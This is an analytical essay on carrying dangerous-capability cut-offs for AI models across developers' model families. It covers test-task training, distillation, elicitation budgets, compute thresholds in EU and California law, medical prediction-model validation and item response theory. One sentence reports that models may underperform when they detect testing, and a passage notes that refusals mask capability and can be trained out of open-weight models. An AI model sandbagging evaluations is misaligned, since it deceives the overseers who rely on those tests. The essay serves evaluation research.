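Scores alone don't show why two model families differ. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine carrying a medical result from Los Angeles to New York when age affects how people respond to treatment but researchers have measured only language skills. The result needs adjusting if New Yorkers' language skills differ because their ages do, but not if New Yorkers are the same age and just learn language earlier. The data on language skills can look identical in both cases. Likewise, if a target family scores ten points higher on average, its models may be more capable, in which case the old cut-off stands, or the developer may have trained them on similar questions, in which case the cut-off should rise by ten points. Telling which is true requires knowing how the developer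 made the models, and developers usually keep much of that secret.

### Training on test-like tasks

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model's family affects its score. It examines practices that are legitimate, unlike training on the test's own answers. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer material to the training mix, or choose the mix that does best on popular benchmarks.

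Researchers compared 56 base models, which have not been tuned for instructions or chat, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). With equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples and 600,000 mathematics examples. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. After the extra training, the model families that had looked clearly superior to others no longer did.

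The researchers also recreated the gap by giving only some of the older models the extra training, which put those models about 9 points ahead on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they gave both groups further training, the advantage disappeared. Memorised answers probably didn't cause the original gap, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had no advantage in the original format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

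If the target family was trained more heavily on test-like tasks than the source family was, its score will tend to overstate the danger. If the source family had more of this training, a cut-off set on it will be too high for the target family, and the regulator may miss a dangerous model. The error is smaller when the training also improves the reference outcome. Practising multiple-choice questions about viruses probably doesn't help much with laboratory work, but practising short hacking tasks may well help with a long attack.

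Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy is to train every model on the same task data before testing. This suits open-weight models particularly well, because malicious users could do that training themselves. For a closed model, testers would need the developer's cooperation.

### Distillation from another developer's model

A developer that trains its model on another model's outputs can pass on only the skills those outputs demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for an odd result in the joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The US models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, on 20 of the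 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so Fable's public outputs would contain few examples of such work. This explanation is The Decoder's reading, not a finding of the two institutes. A developer that put less effort into teaching its model to write exploits would get the same pattern without distillation. In either case, a cut-off based on US models' general coding scores would overstate Kimi K3's ability to write exploits. The error would be smaller for a cut-off on a cyber test, which measures more of the missing skill.

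### Architecture and modality

A threshold may still hold when the architecture changes. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) describes a formula that uses a model's capabilities to predict how well it handles images. The researchers fitted the formula to three of four families (Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma-2) and predicted the results of the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The predictions were close except for a few checkpoints (saved stages of training). Architecture affected the outcome mostly through capability, so knowing the family added little. This is encouraging, but the outcome was performance on more benchmarks, not anything like a complete attack.

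A threshold may not carry over between models when the test and the real-world outcome involve different modalities, or kinds of input. For example, two models might score equally on a text-only hacking test even though only one can read screenshots. If the real attack requires working through a graphical interface, the test understates the danger from that model. More generally, developers favour different skills, and Claude models have their own pattern of results across benchmarks, so models with equal overall scores can differ in the ability the threshold is meant to track.

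### Tools, attempts and token budgets

Developers measure their models differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation by late 2025. Anthropic gave results for long virology questions that allowed five attempts. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts on hacking challenges and cyber ranges, and Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu (brand name Z.ai), though these companies may have used some without reporting them.

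The number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and a 72% chance in 12. This model would cross a 50% threshold with 12 attempts but not with five.

Even routine choices about a test can move a score across a cut-off. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) collected published results for 72 models and found that the same model often had different scores on the same task. The differences were typically within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers often attribute them to prompts, model versions and the number of test questions.

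These errors probably lead testers to miss danger in the target family more often than they cause false alarms. A developer that sets a threshold on its own models knows how to get good results from them. An outside tester has less practice with a new family, so the new models may score below their real ability.

Giving both families the same token budget helps, but the budget should reflect the attacker whom the threshold describes. If the target model costs a fifth as much per token, an attacker with the same money can buy five times as many tokens, and a test with equal tokens would understate what that attacker could do.

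### Refusals and awareness of being tested

A model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that can't do it. If a model refuses 30% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 42%, so a 50% threshold fails to flag it. Testers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported using such versions for its tests on biological and other weapons, and OpenAI said it used them where relevant.

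In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes turned off the external safeguards on the closed US models, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't block the offensive work. With those external safeguards on, the US models might have scored lower, and the gap in ability would have looked smaller than it was. Whether to count refusals depends on what the score is meant to predict. A score lowered by refusals may be a fair forecast of what the public can do with a hosted model whose safeguards work, but not with an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away.

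Models can also underperform because they detect that they are being tested, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could be missed before release.

### Training compute as a predictor

Governments often use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, as an early sign of danger. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But compute only contributes to capability, and model families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount.

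An influential attempt to describe this came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to make it. Researchers had normally fitted one to models of a single family. Ruan and colleagues used 77 public base models from 21 families and proposed two steps, which in simplified form are:

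capability = *ν*<sub>f</sub> + *θ*<sub>f</sub> × log(compute)

log-odds of success on a harder task = *α* + *β* × capability

The subscript f stands for the family and appears only in the equation for capability. Each family has its own starting point and its own rate of turning compute into capability, but the same capability leads to the same success in every family. A threshold carries over when the same value of the predictor leads to the same success in each family, which is true if the predictor is capability but not if it is compute.

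Ruan and colleagues found that three capability measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. Within each family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. Predictions from benchmark scores were much more accurate than predictions from compute. However, this didn't test the method on entirely new families, because families such as Llama-2 had models in both the weaker and stronger groups.

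Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) also allow for differences between families, but in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* they argue that the 2024 method predicted poorly because it used too many separate coefficients. They give each family a hidden efficiency term and assume that model size and training data have the same effect in every family. For a new family without any results, the efficiency term is unknown, so the best guess is that it matches the average family. Their proof that the estimates become accurate assumes that the number of families keeps growing.

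Size and data may not have the same effect everywhere. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements in training work better at larger scales. In his invented example, a design saves only 10% or so of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. If a family's advantage comes from improvements like this, its small models would understate its advantage at the frontier.

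Scaling laws may also often fail to predict performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. They found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the set-up could completely change the trend.

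Model families differ widely in how much capability they get from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. On their main benchmark, MMLU-Pro, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one developer, after accounting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much. At equal compute, that is the difference between scoring 78% and 50%.

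Yet Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. These findings are compatible because the compute used for the top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, far more than the differences in efficiency. Compute works well for distinguishing very large models from very small ones, but a legal threshold has to separate models whose compute may differ by a factor of ten or less, which is harder.

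The efficiency figures are uncertain because some compute numbers for closed models are outside estimates, and part of the apparent efficiency may come from training on test-like tasks, a problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found on MMLU-Pro. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and probably make compute a worse predictor. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

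### Compute thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Either threshold can exclude a model that has dangerous capabilities or include one that doesn't.

Anthropic's models are an example of how a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains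 more efficiently than its competitors. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The objection to a lower threshold is that it catches models that pose little danger. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the former White House adviser David Sacks's argument that the rule would burden smaller developers. Sacks puts the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Using one number for every developer is a problem because he and McCandlish could both be right about the models they have in mind.

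Developers can also get more capability without crossing a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. None of the legal regimes the paper reviews attaches duties to the compute used to run a model.

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP allows for a tenfold difference in efficiency. The estimates for Microsoft and DeepSeek differ by a factor of about 26. If a gap that large existed at the frontier, the more efficient developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lower threshold would still miss it. Lowering the threshold further is reasonable if crossing it only triggers a test, since an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed danger. It is much harder to justify if crossing it triggers expensive safeguards.

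EU law allows such an arrangement. The law firm Pinsent Masons has reported that the Commission can change the compute threshold or add benchmarks to it, and that the EU's AI Office can designate a model because of its capabilities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

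## Testing a risk predictor on models it was not built on

A regulator who doubts that a predictor holds for a new model family can validate it externally, as long as somebody can run the reference test on a few of that family's models. The basic rule is to leave the predictor unchanged. Riley and colleagues explain that medical researchers use the original formula to calculate a risk for every new patient, then compare those risks with what happened. A doctor at a new hospital needs to know how well the existing formula works there, and refitting it first would instead show how well some formula could fit that hospital's data.

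With AI models, testers have to freeze the elicitation as well as the predictor's intercept and slope. They also have to fix the definition of the reference outcome, including which cyber range the models attempt and how much compute they get.

Riley and colleagues recommend a checklist for judging medical data, and two of its questions apply here. The first is whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictor values. A tester who knows that a model did well on short tasks may work harder to get it through the range, which would make the predictor look better than it is. The second is whether the predictors were kept out of the definition of the outcome. If some of the short tasks are copies of steps in the range, the short-task score partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict.

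### An invented example

Suppose testers fitted a predictor on the models of source family A and got

log-odds of completing the range = −6 + 0.08 × score

At a score of 47.5 the log-odds are −2.2, a 10% chance. The regulator wants safeguards on any model with at least that chance, so it sets the cut-off at 47.5. Another developer's family B has four models, which score 40, 50, 60 and 70. Testers run each of them on the range 25 times:

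| Score | Predicted chance | Expected completions | Observed completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 11.9% | 3.0 | 6 |
| 60 | 23.1% | 5.8 | 11 |
| 70 | 40.1% | 10.0 | 16 |
| All four | | 20.2 | 36 |

All four models did better than predicted. The weakest is below the cut-off and would get no safeguards, yet it completed the range in 12% of its runs. Three completions could easily be luck, but the total across all four models is harder to attribute to luck.

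### Discrimination and calibration

The usual measure of discrimination, meaning how well a predictor ranks riskier cases above less risky ones, is the c-statistic. Take one run that completed the range and one that failed, both at random. Then

*c* = P(the completed run had the higher predicted risk) + ½ × P(the two had the same predicted risk)

A perfect ranking gives a *c* of 1, and a random one gives 0.5. In family B, the 36 completed and 64 failed runs make 2,304 pairs. The completed run had the higher predicted risk in 1,463 of them, and 478 were ties. Counting each tie as half, *c* is 0.74. If the predictor's probabilities were exactly right, these four scores would give about 0.72, so it ranks family B's models as well as could be expected.

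The c-statistic uses only the ranking of the predicted risks, so a predictor that halved every risk would get the same value. It also depends on case mix. If family B's models had scored 58, 59, 61 and 62, even a perfect predictor would get a *c* of only about 0.53, because the models would differ so little. A low value on a new family can therefore mean that its models are alike rather than that the predictor has failed.

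Calibration is about whether the probabilities themselves are right. The simplest measure is the observed/expected ratio:

O/E = number of observed outcomes / sum of predicted probabilities

For family B this is 36/20.2, or 1.78, so the models completed the range 78% more often than predicted. Some medical papers report the inverse, predicted divided by observed.

The calibration intercept measures much the same thing in log-odds. Write *L* for the predictor's log-odds, here −6 + 0.08 × score. As Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, set out, researchers fit

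log-odds of the outcome = *γ* + *L*

to the new data, with *L* left as it is, so that *γ* is the only number they estimate. The ideal value is 0. Family B's is 0.92, which means that the odds of completing the range are about 2.5 times what the predictor gives. The O/E ratio varies along the scale, from 2.1 for the model that scored 40 to 1.6 for the one that scored 70, but in log-odds the shift is nearly the same for all four.

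The calibration slope, *S*, comes from a second fit:

log-odds of the outcome = *δ* + *S* × *L*

If the slope *S* is 1, observed risk rises as steeply as predicted risk. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This often happens when researchers build a formula on too little data and it fits chance patterns. If the slope is above 1, the predictions are too close together. Family B's slope is 1.08, so the predictor seems to have the right steepness but the wrong level, which is the easiest kind of error to correct.

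A tester needs more than one of these numbers to see what is wrong. The heart-attack formula that Riley and colleagues tested had an O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. Their breast cancer formula had a reasonable slope of 1.10 but an O/E ratio of 1.27. They also want researchers to plot observed against predicted risk as a smooth curve, since averages over groups can hide errors. In the heart-attack data, nine of the ten groups fell below 20%, the level where the formula began to go wrong. Four models give only four points, too few for a curve, so a tester could easily miss an error between or beyond them.

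### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have sometimes relied on a predictor before validating it. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, developed a predictor of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019, leaving out alerts that came after a doctor had started to act. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the c-statistic was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

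The cut-off also performed poorly. The researchers used a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the software missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at that score, a sensitivity (share of true cases caught) of about a third. It still raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

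Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened. Its predictor was therefore trained to detect sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 comes from this difference in definition, and would probably have appeared at Epic's own test hospitals under Michigan's definition. But Michigan's definition is closer to what a hospital wants to know, since an alert is of little use once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

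*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that c-statistics elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that read only the studies with the best results would have had good reason to trust the software, but might have been quite wrong to do so.

Epic then rebuilt the predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version predicted sepsis much better, with c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.92, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases using Emory's cut-off, and Emory would have had more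 false alarms using Michigan's.

This is about the closest medical parallel to applying a cut-off set on one developer's models to another's. The predictor ranked patients well at all four health systems, but no single cut-off performed the same at all of them, even though each system had tuned the predictor on its own past patients. A good c-statistic on a new model family would be equally weak evidence that the old cut-off still works there.

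### Why no predictor is ever simply "validated"

One successful test doesn't show that a predictor will work elsewhere either. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a validation study only shows how a model performs in one place, at one time, with one way of measuring. They expect performance to vary because patients and measurements differ and both change over time.

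Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the effect of differing patients with a formula that predicts death from covid in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average it predicted too many deaths, with a ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) of 0.65. For a new group of patients, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the formula might predict about four times the true number of deaths or little more than half of it. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it separates patients who die from those who survive, varied less, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.87. They say that this is typical, and that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a predictor is used on new patients.

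Differences in how data are collected can do even more damage to a predictor's accuracy. Researchers trained a program to detect hip fractures in X-rays, and it reached a c-statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when they compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched factors such as the make of the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. The program had apparently relied a good deal on details like which scanner the hospital used. An AI risk predictor could go wrong in the same way if testers had given the strongest models in family A the largest token budgets. It would partly be predicting risk from the budget, and it would fail on a family whose models all had the same budget.

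Van Calster and colleagues warn that measuring a predictor's inputs better in a new setting than in the original one can make its predictions worse. If family A's scores came from quick tests with little elicitation, for example, testing family B more thoroughly would make the predictor overstate family B's risk.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk over time. In Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The c-statistic, which measures how well the score ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. AI developers can replace a model within months, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.2, so a validation on last year's models may already be out of date.

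If doctors act on a high predicted risk and save the patient, the prediction looks wrong. AI testers can mostly avoid this problem, because on a cyber range they can switch off any safeguards added because of the prediction and run the model anyway.

Van Calster and colleagues don't rule out trusting a predictor in a new place, but they recommend a local study before use and monitoring afterwards. They would find good results from tens of varied locations reassuring, though not a guarantee. Riley and colleagues likewise think that each success in a different setting makes success in an untested one more likely. A predictor for AI can be tested in far fewer settings. If it worked for two developers, a regulator could say that it worked on those models, with that range and that budget, but would have little basis for saying it works in general.

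### How many cases a validation needs

The usual guidance in medicine is to have at least 100 events (patients with the outcome) and 100 non-events. It comes partly from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015). The paper tested six published formulas on samples of different sizes drawn from a large set of patient records, and recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. Family B has 36 completions and 64 failures, so it falls below both minimums.

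Even 100 events and 100 non-events may be too few. Snell and colleagues simulated validation studies and found that 200 of each could still leave calibration very uncertain. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a covid formula whose predictions are exactly right was tested 100 times, on 100 imaginary patients each time. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests, purely by chance.

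They therefore prefer to calculate the sample size for each measure separately. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, write out the formulas. For the O/E ratio, the number of cases is

*N* = (1 − *φ*) / (*φ* × SE²)

where *φ* is the share of cases with the outcome and SE is the standard error one is willing to accept for the logarithm of O/E. Suppose the predictor is right about family B, so that about 20% of runs succeed, and the regulator wants a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.25. The SE must then be 0.114, and *N* is 309 runs.

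The calibration slope usually needs more:

*N* = *I*<sub>α</sub> / (SE² × (*I*<sub>α</sub> × *I*<sub>β</sub> − *I*<sub>αβ</sub>²))

*I*<sub>α</sub>, *I*<sub>β</sub> and *I*<sub>αβ</sub> are the averages over the cases of *p*(1 − *p*), *L*² × *p*(1 − *p*) and *L* × *p*(1 − *p*) respectively, where *p* is the predicted risk. The expression in brackets gets larger as the predicted risks spread out, so a family with more varied scores needs fewer runs. If all the models had the same score, the expression would be zero and no number of runs would reveal the slope. Getting an interval 0.3 wide took 949 patients for the covid formula, 408 of them with the outcome, and would take about 1,900 runs for family B's four scores.

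A regulator who cares mainly about the cut-off can calculate the number needed to estimate its sensitivity:

*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × *φ*)

If the cut-off catches about 80% of successful runs and 20% of runs succeed, estimating its sensitivity with a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide requires about 1,230 runs. The ratio of observed to expected successes (O/E) is still worth checking, since a sensitivity of 80% on a strong group of models is weak evidence of how the predictor will perform on the next, weaker group.

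### Why 100 runs are not 100 cases

These numbers don't look impossible. At the roughly 85 dollars AISI paid for a full run on The Last Ones, 1,900 runs would cost about 160,000 dollars. But the formulas assume independent cases, and runs of the same model aren't independent. If one of family B's models is unusually good at moving between machines, all 25 of its runs will tend to go better.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients from one hospital, who share doctors and procedures. They measure it with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With *m* cases per group, the effective number of independent cases is

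*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* points out that a small correlation within groups can matter when the groups are large. In the plan for a workplace trial, *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, a correlation of only 0.037 reduced the effective sample size from 500 participants to 375.

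For AI models, the relevant correlation is the similarity that remains between runs of the same model after the predictor accounts for the model's score. If it is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, and family B's 100 runs are worth 100/5.8, or about 17, independent runs.

With 100 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for family B's O/E ratio would be 1.37 to 2.31, clear evidence that the predictor understates the risk. With 17, the interval is about 0.95 to 3.3. The predictor might still be right, though only barely within the interval, or family B might succeed more than three times as often as predicted. A cautious regulator shouldn't assume by default that the predictor is right merely because the data are consistent with that.

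The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and four models are too few to check it. If the correlation were 0.05, the runs would be equivalent to 45 independent runs, and if it were 0.5, to fewer than 8. Family B's invented results lie almost exactly on a smooth curve, but real results with a correlation of 0.2 rarely would.

Running each model more times doesn't help much. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches the number of models divided by *ρ*, so four models can never count as more than 20 independent runs (4/0.2). Reaching the 309 needed for the O/E ratio would take a family of at least 62 models. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 models, five runs each, would raise the effective number from 17 to 56. No developer has 20 frontier models, though testers could add smaller versions or checkpoints from training. Because these are closely related to the main models and may share their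 peculiarities, they would probably add less than the formula implies.

The points above apply to the relation between score and risk across a family of models. For judging how dangerous one model is, the right evidence is its own runs, and the correlation between them doesn't matter. The model that scored 60 completed the range 11 times out of 25, which puts its true rate between about 27% and 63%. The predictor's 23% is probably too low for that model, regardless of how well it fits the other three.

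### Leaving out one developer at a time

Testers who already have results from several developers can estimate how well a predictor will work on a new developer's models before those models arrive. They leave out one developer at a time, build the predictor on the others' results, and test it on the developer left out. This is called internal–external cross-validation, and *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* used it on four model families. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes it for combined medical studies, where researchers leave out one study at a time. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of formulas for patients with HIV in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, which researchers tested by leaving out one country at a time. The final formula then uses all the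 data.

A risk predictor for AI models should be built without any of one developer's models, then tested on them. If the models were split at random, Claude Opus 4.5 might help build the predictor and Opus 4.6 help test it, so anything peculiar to Anthropic's models would be in both groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls random splitting of patients a weak and inefficient check for much the same reason, since the two halves differ only by chance. Leaving out a developer also matches the regulator's situation, in which a new company presents a model unlike those already tested.

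A risk predictor can be accurate on average and still be far off in particular populations. Riley and colleagues describe a formula for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that researchers checked in 12 studies. The average ratio of expected to observed clots was 1.02, where 1 is perfect. But the formula predicted far too many clots in some studies and far too few in others, so the 95% prediction interval for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72. The confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.32, covers only the uncertainty in the average. It narrows as studies accumulate, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real differences between populations.

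Suppose testers have results from five AI developers, leave out each in turn, and get O/E ratios of 0.60, 0.80, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.67. The calculation uses logarithms, so that a ratio of 2 is as far from 1 as a ratio of ½. A simple prediction interval for the next developer is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *k* is the number of developers, *s* is the standard deviation of their log ratios, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger when *k* is small. Here the mean is 0, *s* is 0.39 and *t* is 2.78. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 0.30 to 3.3.

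A predictor that was never wrong by more than a factor of 1.67 could easily be wrong by a factor of three on the next family. If the average predicted risk in that family were 10%, the true rate might be from 3% to 33%. A ratio like Family B's 1.78 would not be unusual. Data from ten developers with the same spread would narrow the interval for this ratio to between 0.39 and 2.5, and data from an unlimited number would narrow it only to between 0.46 and 2.2.

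Some of the spread between the five ratios would be due to chance, since each is based on a handful of models. Medical researchers separate chance from real differences between groups with a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates how much the groups would differ if each had unlimited data. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* describes a study that did this with only five groups, Norway's four health regions and its private hospitals, using a statistical correction for the small number of groups. The same correction would be sensible for five AI developers, but it can't replace data from developers that weren't included.

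The interval also assumes that the sixth developer could as easily have been one of the five. That is doubtful if the five are large American companies that sell access to closed models and the sixth releases open weights. If one of the five distilled another's model, leaving out either developer is an easier test than it looks, because the predictor was still built on a near copy of the omitted model.

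## Putting different developers' models on one capability scale

Leaving out one developer at a time works only if every developer's models have scores on the same proxy test, and often they don't. OpenAI reports results on its own cyber ranges, and Anthropic on its own collection of smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). Last year's models may also have no scores on this year's tests. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, can place these models on one ability scale if enough of them have scores on some of the same tests.

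### How shared tasks link different tests

In IRT, an item is a single question or task. The simplest version of the theory is

P(model solves the item) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. Put another way, the log-odds of success are *θ* − *b*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is higher by 1 succeeds 73% of the time. Other versions add a slope, so that some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, or a minimum chance of success for multiple-choice questions that a model can guess.

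Suppose model A attempts hacking tasks 1 and 2 many times, and model B attempts tasks 2 and 3:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | – |
| Model B | – | 70% | 30% |

Model A averages 60% and model B only 50%, but model B took a harder test. We can compare them because both attempted task 2. The probabilities depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so we can put the zero of the scale anywhere, and it is easiest to set task 2's difficulty to 0. Model A's ability is then the log-odds of 40%, which is −0.41, and model B's is the log-odds of 70%, which is 0.85. From the other two results, task 1 has a difficulty of about −1.8 and task 3 of about 1.7. Model B's odds of solving any given task are 3.5 times model A's. The formula also predicts the missing results: model A should solve task 3 about 11% of the time, and model B should solve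 task 1 about 93% of the time.

All of this depends on task 2. If model B's developer trained it on very similar tasks, the 70% may come from practice. If model B is in fact no more capable than model A, task 3 has a difficulty of only 0.44, and model A should solve it 30% of the time, not 11%. The percentages in the table fit both explanations equally well. With more shared tasks, testers could at least check whether model B's lead is about the same on each.

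*Rating the Raters* (2026) compares how language models and people rate hate speech, linking the two scales through a single shared item, sentiment. Some of the other items still didn't match. The item "hate speech" was lower on the models' scale than on the human one, and "dehumanize" was higher.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses a version of IRT for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats a whole benchmark as one item, with a model's percentage score in place of its chance of success. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula as

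expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with three scores or fewer to keep plenty of overlap between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks at 41. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and some of its staff co-wrote it, though Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

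Benchmark scores alone don't determine where a capability scale starts or how large its units are. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and may revisit the two values as new models and benchmarks appear, so a regulator that wrote a cut-off of 155 into a rule would also have to name the version of the index.

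A benchmark's slope affects how precisely a score places a model on the capability scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the range, a five-percentage-point error in the score shifts the estimated capability by about 2.5 index points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI.

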